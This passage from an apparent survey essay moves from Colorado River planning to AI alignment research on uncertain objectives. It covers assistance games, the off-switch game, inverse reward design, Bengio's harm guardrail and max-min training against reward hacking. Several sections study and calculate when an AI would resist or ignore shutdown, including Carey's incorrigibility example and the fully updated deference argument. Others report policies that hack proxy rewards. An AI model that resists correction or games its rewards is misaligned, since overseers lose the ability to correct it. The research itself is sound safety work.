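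The decision resembles an adaptive plan, with the two lake levels as triggers, but it lacks the prepared actions that such plans normally include. If Lake Mead is forecast to approach 1,000 feet within the next 12 months, the Department has to consult about further measures, which have not been chosen in advance. This leaves room for the states to reach an agreement, but the talks will use up some of the warning time.

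The analysis gave the Department strong evidence that No Action performed worst at both lakes, and that larger cuts combined with lower releases from Lake Powell offered much better protection in dry futures. Those conclusions hold under every demand assumption the Bureau tested, but they do not determine how large a cut the added protection is worth. The Department judged that the Preferred option "appropriately balances" the two. That is a value judgement, and people could reject it while accepting every simulation.

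The states' dispute was largely about who should bear the cuts. When the Department signed the decision, Arizona, California and Nevada had not settled how large future shortages should be or how to divide them, and the seven states had not agreed on how to coordinate the two reservoirs. More flow sequences would not have resolved these disagreements. In February, Castle and colleagues had predicted lawsuits whichever option the Department chose, and urged it to use its legal powers as broadly as possible.

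Because the rules cover a shorter period, less depends on the original uncertainty set. The Bureau simulated conditions until 2060, but the first rules have to work for only two years before the Department replaces them. The Department plans to start reviewing them in October 2027 and issue the next rules by August 2028, when it will know how wet or dry the first years have been.

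## AI systems that are uncertain which human objective is right

On the Colorado, simulations could not settle a dispute about what people value. Designers of AI systems are uncertain about this from the start. One response is to give the system a set of candidate objectives and have it learn from people which one is right.

### Assistance games

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a game, now usually called an assistance game, between a human and an AI system. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. The AI starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$, and these values make up its candidate-objective set. Its goal is always to increase the human's reward, so if it sees someone drink coffee every morning, it should learn to make them coffee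 rather than to want coffee itself.

Because the players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the AI. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the AI makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. An AI that saw her do this and assumed she was working alone would conclude that $\theta$ was between 0.5 and 1. If it considered all those values equally likely, it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. She does better to make one of each. They are worth 0.04 less to her than two paperclips, but the AI then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

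*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that an AI may learn little from someone who isn't trying to teach it. Suppose the AI considers two goals equally likely. Under the first, the only sensible action is to fill the kettle. Under the second, filling the kettle and opening the fridge are equally good. If the person fills the kettle, the probability of the first goal rises only to two thirds, even if people never make mistakes. The paper proposes that the human choose actions that teach and that the AI interpret them as teaching. It gives conditions under which this matches the best joint strategy for the whole game.

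### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study when an AI would let people stop it. The AI has an action in mind and can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the AI off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 under one candidate objective, with probability 0.6, and −10 under another, with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. Acting is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average. A perfectly informed human would allow the action only if the first candidate were right, so deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$.

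| Candidates in the set | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | 0 | **6** |
| only the first | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If $U$ is the value of the action, the gain from deferring over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}.$$

Here the two terms are 6 and 4, so the gain is 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better if the AI assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

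If the designers delete the second candidate, the AI calculates that acting and deferring are both worth 10, so it no longer has a reason to let people prevent the action. But the deletion does not change what people want, and if the second objective is the true one, the action is still worth −10.

Human error makes this worse. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ under either candidate. With both candidates in the set, deferring is worth $6 - 10e$, which is better than acting if $e$ is below 0.4. In this example, this limit on $e$ equals the probability of the second candidate whenever that probability is below one half. An AI that gives the second candidate a probability of 1 percent will therefore override anyone it expects to be wrong more than 1 percent of the time. An AI with only one candidate will override anyone it expects to have any chance of being wrong.

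An AI is sometimes right not to let a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

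Making the AI as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In the original paper's simulations, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it more willing to defer but worse at choosing an action to propose, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

An assistance game needs a set of candidates, and Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a way to generate one. Designers write a reward function with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence about what they want in those situations and poor evidence about any others. The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a proxy reward $\tilde{w}$ if it leads to behaviour they would truly value in the training environment $\tilde{M}$:

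$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{true reward under } w^* \text{ when the AI optimises } \tilde{w} \text{ in } \tilde{M}]\big).$$

Here $w^*$ is the true reward and $\beta$ is the designer's assumed skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests this on grid maps. A designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, and the training map contains only dirt, grass and the target. The test map also has lava, which covers 5 percent of it. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive straight through the lava. Under inverse reward design, the set includes reward functions that penalise lava heavily and others that reward it, because all of them would have produced the same behaviour on the training map. The robot scores each route by its worst result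 over a sample of these functions and chooses the route with the highest score, so it goes around the lava.

Even when it had no label for lava and had to work from 50 raw measurements of the terrain, the robot that was uncertain about the true reward entered lava less often than the robot that took the designer's reward literally. Both robots did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that recognised only the three familiar terrains. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The uncertain robot faced a harder inference, because it had to infer the possible true rewards from behaviour planned on terrain the classifier had already labelled.

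The maximin step makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, so it would go around a pot of gold. It also makes the robot's choice depend on what counts as zero. Suppose route 1 is better than route 2 by 5 points under one candidate and worse by 1 point under another. If route 2 counts as zero, the worst score for route 1 is −1, so the robot selects route 2. If route 1 counts as zero, the worst score for route 2 is −5, so the robot selects route 1. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers got the best results by using average behaviour in training as the zero point. This resembles the way Liu and colleagues compare a policy with a reference policy.

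This method bases the set on what the designer tested, so the set is easier to defend than a list drawn up by hand. But the method can only select from the reward functions the prior allows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it can't work well unless those functions include a reasonable approximation to the true one. For example, if the robot perceived terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighting of the three colours would express what the designer wanted.

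### When every candidate favours the same action

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a system can be uncertain about the objective and still have no reason to obey a shutdown command. In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$. $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error and the AI uses $2 + 52\theta$ instead.

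The AI with the error still doesn't know $\theta$, but it values the risky action at either 2 or 54. That action is best under both candidates, so nothing the human does can change the AI's choice. A sign error combined with $\theta = 1$ has a probability of 5 percent and loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human does better without the AI. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty AI would ignore it.

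Carey then tried several repairs:

- If programmers hard-code the AI to obey the button, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the situations in which the button works, it will.
- If they reward it for shutting down, it shuts down even when its objective is correct.
- If they pay it exactly what it would lose by shutting down, the result depends on whether avoiding the button brings it a tiny cost or a tiny gain.

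Carey recommends a shutdown module small enough for programmers to verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove it even when the system's prior or reward function is wrong. This is a much weaker requirement than a correct candidate set, but he does not show how to build such a system.

### Fully updated deference

Carey's example involves a programmer's mistake, but a second objection applies even if the code does exactly what the programmers intended. The essay *updated deference*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI will have no reason to defer to people once it has learned everything it can from them. If it can foresee this, it may resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

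The earlier example can illustrate the argument. Suppose if the second candidate is right and the human switches the AI off, people pursue the objective themselves and achieve a result worth 5. An AI that had learned this objective could achieve 8. Deferring is then worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5 = 8$. If the AI instead avoids shutdown, learns which candidate is right and acts on it, the result is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 8 = 9.2$.

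If the AI's set of candidate objectives includes the right one, people also benefit when the AI keeps running. The danger arises when the set omits the right objective, because the AI has the same reason to avoid shutdown however bad its candidates are. Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn much from human behaviour. But according to the essay, the AI has reason to defer only if it believes that people act on the true objective, and an AI with that belief can learn from watching them. When it can learn no more, it acts on the average of the remaining candidates, which is equivalent to having a single fixed objective.

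*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this argument between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute. Its example is an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only what colour the paperclips should be.

Russell answers that an AI could become certain of such a bad objective only if its designers gave every other objective a probability of zero, so they should start with a weak, broad prior. He adds that the set of objectives the AI considers need not contain the exact right one. If it includes an objective that gives people 99.9 percent of what they could have had, people will probably still do far better than they could on their own.

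Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that with any learning rule people currently know how to write down, the AI's average objective at that point would be far from what people value. The post concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human objectives that nobody can correct.

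Russell is right about the paperclip example, but a broad prior has drawbacks. Carey points out that no computer could reason over all possible worlds and values, so programmers would need shortcuts, any of which could exclude the truth. A nearly correct reward function is also less reassuring than it sounds, because one that ignores lava leads to the same behaviour as the true one on the training map. Designers would need to know that the two also agree in untested conditions.

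Russell also argues that continuing to observe is an action, which the AI would submit for approval unless it was certain of the answer. This argument holds if the human correctly applies one of the AI's candidate objectives. In the numerical example, a perfectly informed human would let the AI keep running, so it would lose nothing by asking. The AI gains from resisting only if it expects people to stop it when its candidate objectives imply they should not, as people would if they realised that all the candidates were wrong.

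### Learning the wrong objective from people

An AI that misinterprets what people do can infer the wrong objective even when its uncertainty set contains the right one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies AI errors about which options people have. For example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in bright packaging because she did not notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes bright packaging and high prices.

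The researchers simulated this on four grid maps with lava. The simulated human demonstrated the best route among her real options, and the robot inferred her reward function from that route while assuming she had a different set of options. The true reward function was always among the robot's candidates. The table shows how much worse the robot performed than one that knew her real options. A negative number means the wrong assumption improved the robot's performance.

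| The robot's assumed options | Human has the best option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| some of her real options | yes | 0.04 |
| all of them and others | yes | −0.04 |
| some of them and others | yes | −0.001 |
| all of them and others | no | 0.23 |
| some of them and others | no | **2.06** |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a loss of 24.7. In such cases, the human can choose only among poor routes and takes the least bad. The robot wrongly assumes that she had better routes and leaves out the even worse ones she rejected. Her choice then looks like the worst available, so the robot infers that she likes lava.

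Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a larger set when assuming which options a human has. This resembles Lempert and colleagues' advice to keep implausible futures, although the set contains human options rather than objectives. The evidence for Freedman and colleagues' suggestion is limited because they mostly drew the options at random instead of basing them on real human limitations.

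Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved more general results about inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers a reward function from behaviour. The AI has to assume a discount rate, which determines how much less people value a reward if they have to wait for it. Skalse and Abate measured the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1. They proved that for a wide class of methods, an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can make the inferred reward function differ from the true one by at least 0.5, which means the two are nearly unrelated. The same is true of small errors about how actions affect the world.

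For example, suppose a person values a reward one step away at 95 percent of an immediate one, but the AI assumes 96 percent. Consider a reward function that gives 960 for entering a room and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 96 percent the two amounts cancel, so the AI treats this function as equivalent to one with no reward or penalty for the room. At the person's actual rate, the penalty counts for only 950, so each visit has a net value of 10. If both amounts were scaled up, this difference could outweigh everything else she cares about.

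These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate do not estimate how often such errors occur in practice. Errors in some assumptions also matter much less. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that methods which assume perfect human choices tolerate no error in that assumption, while a common model of noisy choice tolerates many kinds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the noisy model still ranks policies correctly when its assumed noise level is wrong. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might avoid some of the worst cases by allowing fewer reward functions, but warn that the remaining set must still contain the true one.

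An AI can sometimes detect that its set of candidate objectives is wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) observes that the usual methods consider which candidate is correct, but not whether any of them is. It proposes measuring how well the candidates explain what a person does, and learning less from behaviour that none of them explains. The researchers demonstrated this on a robot arm that people guided by hand. Carey describes a case in which a similar check would fail, because an AI that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one may predict every human choice correctly and still do the wrong thing.

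A person's true objective may not be a reward function. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2025) argues that people sometimes find neither of two options better without finding them equal. Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother, would probably still be torn if one option became slightly better. If so, no reward function can fully describe what he values, however many a set contains, because a reward function gives each option a number and so must rank one higher or make them equal. Disagreement among the functions in a set could represent his dilemma, and Wang explores a solution that uses an ensemble. But an assistance game treats this disagreement as uncertainty about which function is true, and averages over it.

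### Bounding harm with the most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a guardrail that blocks an action if its risk of harm may be too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the guardrail instead uses the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, it can't underestimate the true risk.

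That rule would let any absurd theory block everything, so the method also considers how well each theory fits the data. Let $P(\tau \mid D)$ be the probability of theory $\tau$ given data $D$, and let $P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$ be the chance of harm that the theory gives to action $x$. The guardrail uses the estimate from the theory

$$\tilde{\tau} = \arg\max_{\tau}\ P(\tau \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau).$$

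For example, suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1% | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 60% | **0.060** |

The average chance of harm is 8.7 percent, but the guardrail uses the third theory's 60 percent. If more data reduced that theory's probability to 0.01 and raised the first theory's to 0.79, the second theory would have the largest product and the guardrail's estimate would fall to 10 percent.

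Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent observations, this estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm, but the theorem does not give the number needed. For data that are not independent, they give bounds that hold only with a certain probability, which is lower for tighter bounds. The set of theories can also include different interpretations of what people mean by "harm", so the same set covers part of the uncertainty about objectives.

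The proof requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. If the designers had left out the third theory, the guardrail would have used the second theory's 10 percent even if the real risk was 60 percent. More data might not reveal the mistake, because when the true theory is missing, the probabilities concentrate on the theories that best predict the observations. Such a theory can predict ordinary events well but miss a rare disaster.

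Another weakness is that the system estimating harm might have its own goals and give misleading answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed set of data, without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose errors combine to cause serious harm. This guarantee is relative to what a reasoner with the same prior and data would conclude, not to the truth, so even an honest predictor can miss a danger if the data and the prior give too little warning of it.

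Someone also has to decide how much risk the guardrail should allow. Duffey's *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) argues that this is a value judgement that better predictions can't settle. It proposes simulating each policy over a sample of possible futures and human values, and rejecting the policy if the chance of an unacceptable result or the average loss in the worst cases exceeds limits set by an institution. Planners do something similar with an ensemble, but Duffey assigns probabilities to both the futures and the values, so people who disagree about those probabilities could disagree about which policies pass.

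## Worst-case training over sets of reward functions

In worst-case training, designers choose a set of reward functions and train a policy by maximin, looking for the policy whose worst result over the set is best. They don't need to give each candidate objective a probability, as they would for assistance games or the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose. The guarantee then depends heavily on how they decide which reward functions to include.

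### Reward hacking and correlated proxies

Reward hacking is hard to define exactly. If designers trained a system on the true reward with its sign reversed, the true reward would fall, but few people would call this hacking, because the reversed reward was never a reasonable proxy. A definition also has to specify how bad a result must be to count as hacking, since a system that gives mediocre answers has not necessarily exploited anything. Skalse and colleagues (2022) looked for unhackable proxies and found that they must be equivalent to the true reward up to scale.

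*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) addresses both problems with a reference policy. It argues that designers choose a proxy because it seems to match the true objective in the behaviour they have in mind. For a traffic controller, that behaviour is ordinary driving, in which higher speeds correlate with shorter journeys.

Let $z$ stand for a situation together with an action, and let $\mu_{\text{ref}}(z)$ be the share of time the reference policy spends in $z$, with later moments counting for less. Rescale the proxy reward $P$ and the true reward $R$ so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Their correlation is then

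$$r = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[P(z)\,R(z)\big],$$

and $P$ is a correlated proxy if $r$ is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

The definition fits five standard tests. In each one, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy alone made the true reward much worse. The last two columns give the true reward, where higher is better.

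| Test | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | rewards average speed instead of short journeys | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic | omits the political cost of restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 |
| Glucose | favours cheap insulin treatment over the patient's health | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Chatbot | uses a small model of human preferences instead of a large one | 16.4 | 9.2 |
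| Tomato | gives full marks for standing where all the plants look watered | 5.9 | 2.4 |

In the traffic test, a car controlled by the policy stopped on the slip road and stayed there, blocking the cars behind it. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation in ordinary driving did not indicate this risk.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained policies with a penalty for departing from the reference policy, a method they call ORPO. The trained policies beat the reference policy in all five tests. The penalty is based on how often the trained and reference policies reach each situation, whereas developers of language models usually penalise differences in the actions chosen. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but not for longer tasks. In the glucose test, a policy could barely differ from the reference policy in its actions, giving slightly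 less insulin at each step, and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

### The least favourable reward

Liu and colleagues object that ORPO's guarantee against the least favourable reward is weak. They also point out that its developers chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the true reward, which designers normally can't see. Their own method trains against every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy:

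$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_r}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu_\pi}[R(z)], \qquad \mathcal{R}_r = \big\{R:\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[PR] = r\big\}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\mu_\pi$ is the share of time it spends in each $z$, and every $R$ has the same average and spread as before.

The set constrains rewards only through the reference policy's behaviour, so the first step is to express the new policy's average reward in terms of that behaviour. Let $L(z) = \mu_\pi(z)/\mu_{\text{ref}}(z)$, which is 3 if the new policy is in $z$ three times as often as the reference policy. The new policy's average reward is then the reference policy's average of $L \times R$. Minimising this over the set gives a reward function that penalises whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy, as far as the correlation with the proxy allows. An algorithm can calculate this reward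 function directly, update the policy against it, and repeat.

The same calculation gives Theorem 1. If the true reward $R^*$ is in the set, and the new policy never enters a $z$ that the reference policy never enters, then

$$J(\pi, R^*) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R^*)\ \ge\ r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}.$$

- $J$ is a policy's average true reward, so the left side is the new policy's gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward.
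- $\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]$ is the new policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average.
- $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) is the average of $(L-1)^2$ under the reference policy. It is zero if the two policies behave identically, and it grows as they diverge.

Suppose the reference policy shows a certain behaviour a third of the time, and the new policy always shows it. Then $L$ is 3 for that behaviour and 0 for everything else, so $\chi^2 = \tfrac13 \times 4 + \tfrac23 \times 1 = 2$. If the behaviour scores one standard deviation above average on the proxy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] = 1$ and the bound simplifies to $r - \sqrt{1-r^2}$.

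At $r = 0.8$ the bound is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$, so the new policy gains at least 0.2 standard deviations of true reward. At $r = 0.6$ the bound is $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, so it does not rule out reward hacking. The bound is zero at $r \approx 0.71$.

The result is easier to see with angles. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so a true reward with a correlation of 0.8 is about 37 degrees from the proxy, and one with a correlation of 0.6 is about 53 degrees from it. The new policy's departure from the reference policy, $L - 1$, is 45 degrees from the proxy in this example. The true reward rises if the angle between it and the departure is less than 90 degrees. In the worst case, the true reward and the departure are on opposite sides of the proxy, so their angles add up. The total is 82 degrees at $r = 0.8$, where the true reward still rises, and 98 degrees at $r = 0.6$, where it falls.

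Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a bound that gives 0.19 and −0.22 in these two cases. It is also positive exactly when the angles add up to less than 90 degrees. Theorem 1 therefore gives a more accurate figure for the gain, but any policy that passes under Theorem 1 also passes under the older bound.

### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

The rarer a behaviour is under the reference policy, the higher it must score on the proxy for the bound to be positive. If the reference policy produces the behaviour 1 percent of the time and the new policy always does, $\chi^2$ is 99. With $r = 0.8$, the behaviour then has to score about six standard deviations above average.

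If the reference policy never shows the behaviour, no score is high enough, because the correlation does not limit the reward for that behaviour. Designers could find a correlation of 0.99 between speed and journey time in ordinary driving and still know nothing about the reward for parking on a slip road, so Theorem 1 excludes any policy that parks there.

The theorem also excludes beneficial new behavior, for the same reason. Laidlaw and colleagues note that their bound cannot show an improvement that requires doing something the reference policy never does. This is a serious limit for designers who want a system to find better methods than the ones people already use.

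It is also hard to check whether a policy meets the condition. Designers estimate $L$ with a second neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. In the pandemic and glucose tests, this network detected no behaviour outside the reference policy's range, but Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed rare events. In the tomato test, where they could count such events directly, their policy spent about one part in 100,000 of its time in situations absent from their sample of the reference policy's behaviour. Those situations could lower the policy's reward by any amount unless designers also assume a limit on how bad a reward can be.

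### The correlation that nobody measured

Liu and colleagues ran their method on the same five tests. They say there is no principled way to choose $r$, so they tried a range of values and selected the one whose policy had the best worst-case result. The table shows the worst-case result for ORPO and for max-min training, with the reference policy scored as zero. The last column is based on the true reward, which they did not use in training.

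| Test | Selected $r$ | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min | Values of $r$ at which max-min beat the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −268 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −63 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −28 | −1.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | −1.5 | −1.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 | not reported |

Max-min training improved the worst case in all five tests, often by a very large margin. At the selected values of $r$, its policies also earned more true reward than the reference policy in every test. But every worst case was still below zero, so the theorem did not rule out reward hacking in any test.

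The negative numbers also show a problem with the training. A policy that copied the reference policy would score zero, so fully solving the max-min problem would never give a negative score. Either training stopped well short of the best policy or the worst-case estimates are poor. The results for the traffic policy trained at $r = 0.3$ are evidence for the second explanation. Its reported worst case is −2,795 if the real correlation is 0.1, −268 if it is 0.3 and −82 if it is 0.5, and no values of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]$ and $\chi^2$ in Theorem 1 produce all three figures.

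Another problem is that the researchers chose $r$ by the worst-case result, even though $r$ determines which reward functions belong to the set. This is like letting a water utility choose the range of droughts in which its plan looks best. The results also depended heavily on $r$. The researchers report the true reward for nine values of $r$ in each of four tests. In 23 of those 36 cases, the max-min policy earned less than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by the definition above.

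They trained policies at one value of $r$ and calculated the worst case at others to see what happens if the real correlation differs from the assumed one. These are the results for the tomato test.

| Assumed in training | Real $r$ = 0.1 | Real $r$ = 0.4 | Real $r$ = 0.7 | Real $r$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.34 | −1.12 | −0.74 | −0.27 |
| 0.4 | −1.66 | −1.37 | −0.70 | −0.05 |
| 0.7 | −2.10 | −1.82 | −1.33 | −0.66 |
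| 0.9 | −9.10 | −8.92 | −7.60 | −5.49 |

Every policy does better when the real correlation is higher. This follows from Theorem 1 whenever the policy gains proxy reward, so designers who underestimate $r$ still have a valid guarantee, while those who overestimate it may not. The policy trained for a correlation of 0.9 should outperform the others when the real correlation is 0.9, but the bottom row shows that it does worst, which again suggests that training fell short.

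Liu and colleagues suggest that designers who know nothing about $r$ start with a moderate value, around 0.3 to 0.4. These values worked in the traffic and tomato tests but produced policies worse than the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose tests, so the advice is not safe in general.

They also outline a way to measure $r$, though they did not use it. Designers could obtain the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, calculate the correlation, and use the lower end of its confidence interval. If 100 judgements gave a correlation of 0.8, the usual 95 percent interval would be 0.72 to 0.86, and using 0.72 would make the bound in the one-third example barely positive, at about 0.02. If 50 judgements gave the same correlation, the interval would start at 0.67 and the bound would be about −0.07. These figures assume that the judgements are independent, which would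 not be true of judgements about successive moments of one car journey.

### Rewards built from known features

A set defined only by correlation contains many reward functions that no person would hold. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a smaller set, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. In the traffic test, the proxy's features are speed, acceleration and the gap between cars.

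The table gives the worst case over this smaller set. For each test, the researchers first used the proxy's own features, then the features of the true reward. The true traffic reward replaces speed with journey time, and the true pandemic reward adds political cost.

| Training method | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
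| Max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear max-min | **+0.20** | −0.12 | **+0.65** | −0.17 |

The two figures in bold are the only positive worst cases that either max-min method achieved, and they depend entirely on the list of features. Over the full set of correlated rewards, the same two policies have worst cases of −11,900 and −682,000. Even the guarantee for the smaller set no longer holds if the true reward uses a feature that the designers left out. Planners face a similar problem when they use a short list of scenarios, except that here a realistic omission was enough to make the worst case negative.

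Even so, the linear policies earned more true reward than the ordinary max-min policies in both tests. The smaller set also helps designers find weaknesses. For the max-min traffic policy, the least favourable reward puts almost all its weight on the gap between cars, so designers would know to check first whether the policy makes cars follow each other too closely. The researchers did not try the linear method on the other three tests. In the glucose test, for example, they lacked the medical knowledge to choose among the many measures of health.

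### An angle around the proxy

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) had earlier measured the angle between reward functions differently. It treated a reward function as a list of numbers, one for each situation and action, and removed the parts that don't affect how the function ranks policies. Two reward functions at an angle of zero rank all policies the same way.

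Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To measure how often this happens in reinforcement learning, the researchers generated pairs of true and proxy rewards for small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, and trained policies on the proxy with increasing intensity. The true reward rose at first and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments.

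Their explanation is geometric. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it towards the point that scores highest on the proxy. Early steps can go almost in the proxy's direction. When training reaches a face, it must follow the surface, and each further turn takes it farther from that direction. If the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, any step less than $90° - \theta$ from the proxy's direction must increase the true reward. Designers can therefore stop training when the next step would exceed that angle. If $\theta$ is 37°, they would stop before a step more than 53° from the proxy's direction.

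This rule prevents the late fall in true reward, but it may stop training while the true reward is still rising, because the designers do not know which reward function in the set is the true one. Karwowski and colleagues also derived a way to train for the worst case over a set of possible reward functions.

Here the size of the set depends on the angle $\theta$. The researchers could calculate it because they had generated both rewards, but designers who do not know the true reward cannot. Unlike the correlation, the angle covers situations that the reference policy never enters. A guarantee based on it could therefore extend to parking on the slip road, provided the designers knew how far the proxy was from the truth there. The later work on correlated proxies uses the correlation, which lacks that coverage but which designers could estimate from behaviour they can observe.

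### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models usually learn the proxy from data. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. If they train an ensemble of reward models, they can treat each one as a candidate objective and use the lowest or the average score. The spread of the ensemble then determines the size of the set, and the guarantee depends on either the true objective lying within that spread or the models' errors canceling out.

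Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) tested such ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* and found that they reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members had differed since pretraining (the initial, general training) worked better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training. Some forms of hacking persisted even then, because all the members made similar errors.

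Two papers have made this result more precise. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members are unbiased, the shortfall from the best achievable true reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of members. Quadrupling the ensemble therefore halves the shortfall, but adding members does not remove a mistake they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) splits the members' errors into a part they share and a part that differs between them, and disagreement among the members reveals only the part that differs.

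Suppose three reward models all score long answers too highly. They give a short, correct answer scores of 6, 7 and 8, and a long, wrong answer 9, 9 and 9. Taking the lowest score selects the wrong answer, and the scores vary more for the correct one. Climate models can share errors too, but no one is searching for a future that they all get wrong. Training a language model is in effect a search for shared errors, because it favours whatever answers the reward models score highly.

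*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows this happening in a language model trained on the judgements of several other models and tested on school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's score kept rising. The same happened with a single judge, though the score rose less smoothly. In Liu and colleagues' chatbot test, an ensemble raised the true reward from 15.97 under the reference policy to 16.12, compared with 16.32 for max-min training and 16.51 for ORPO.

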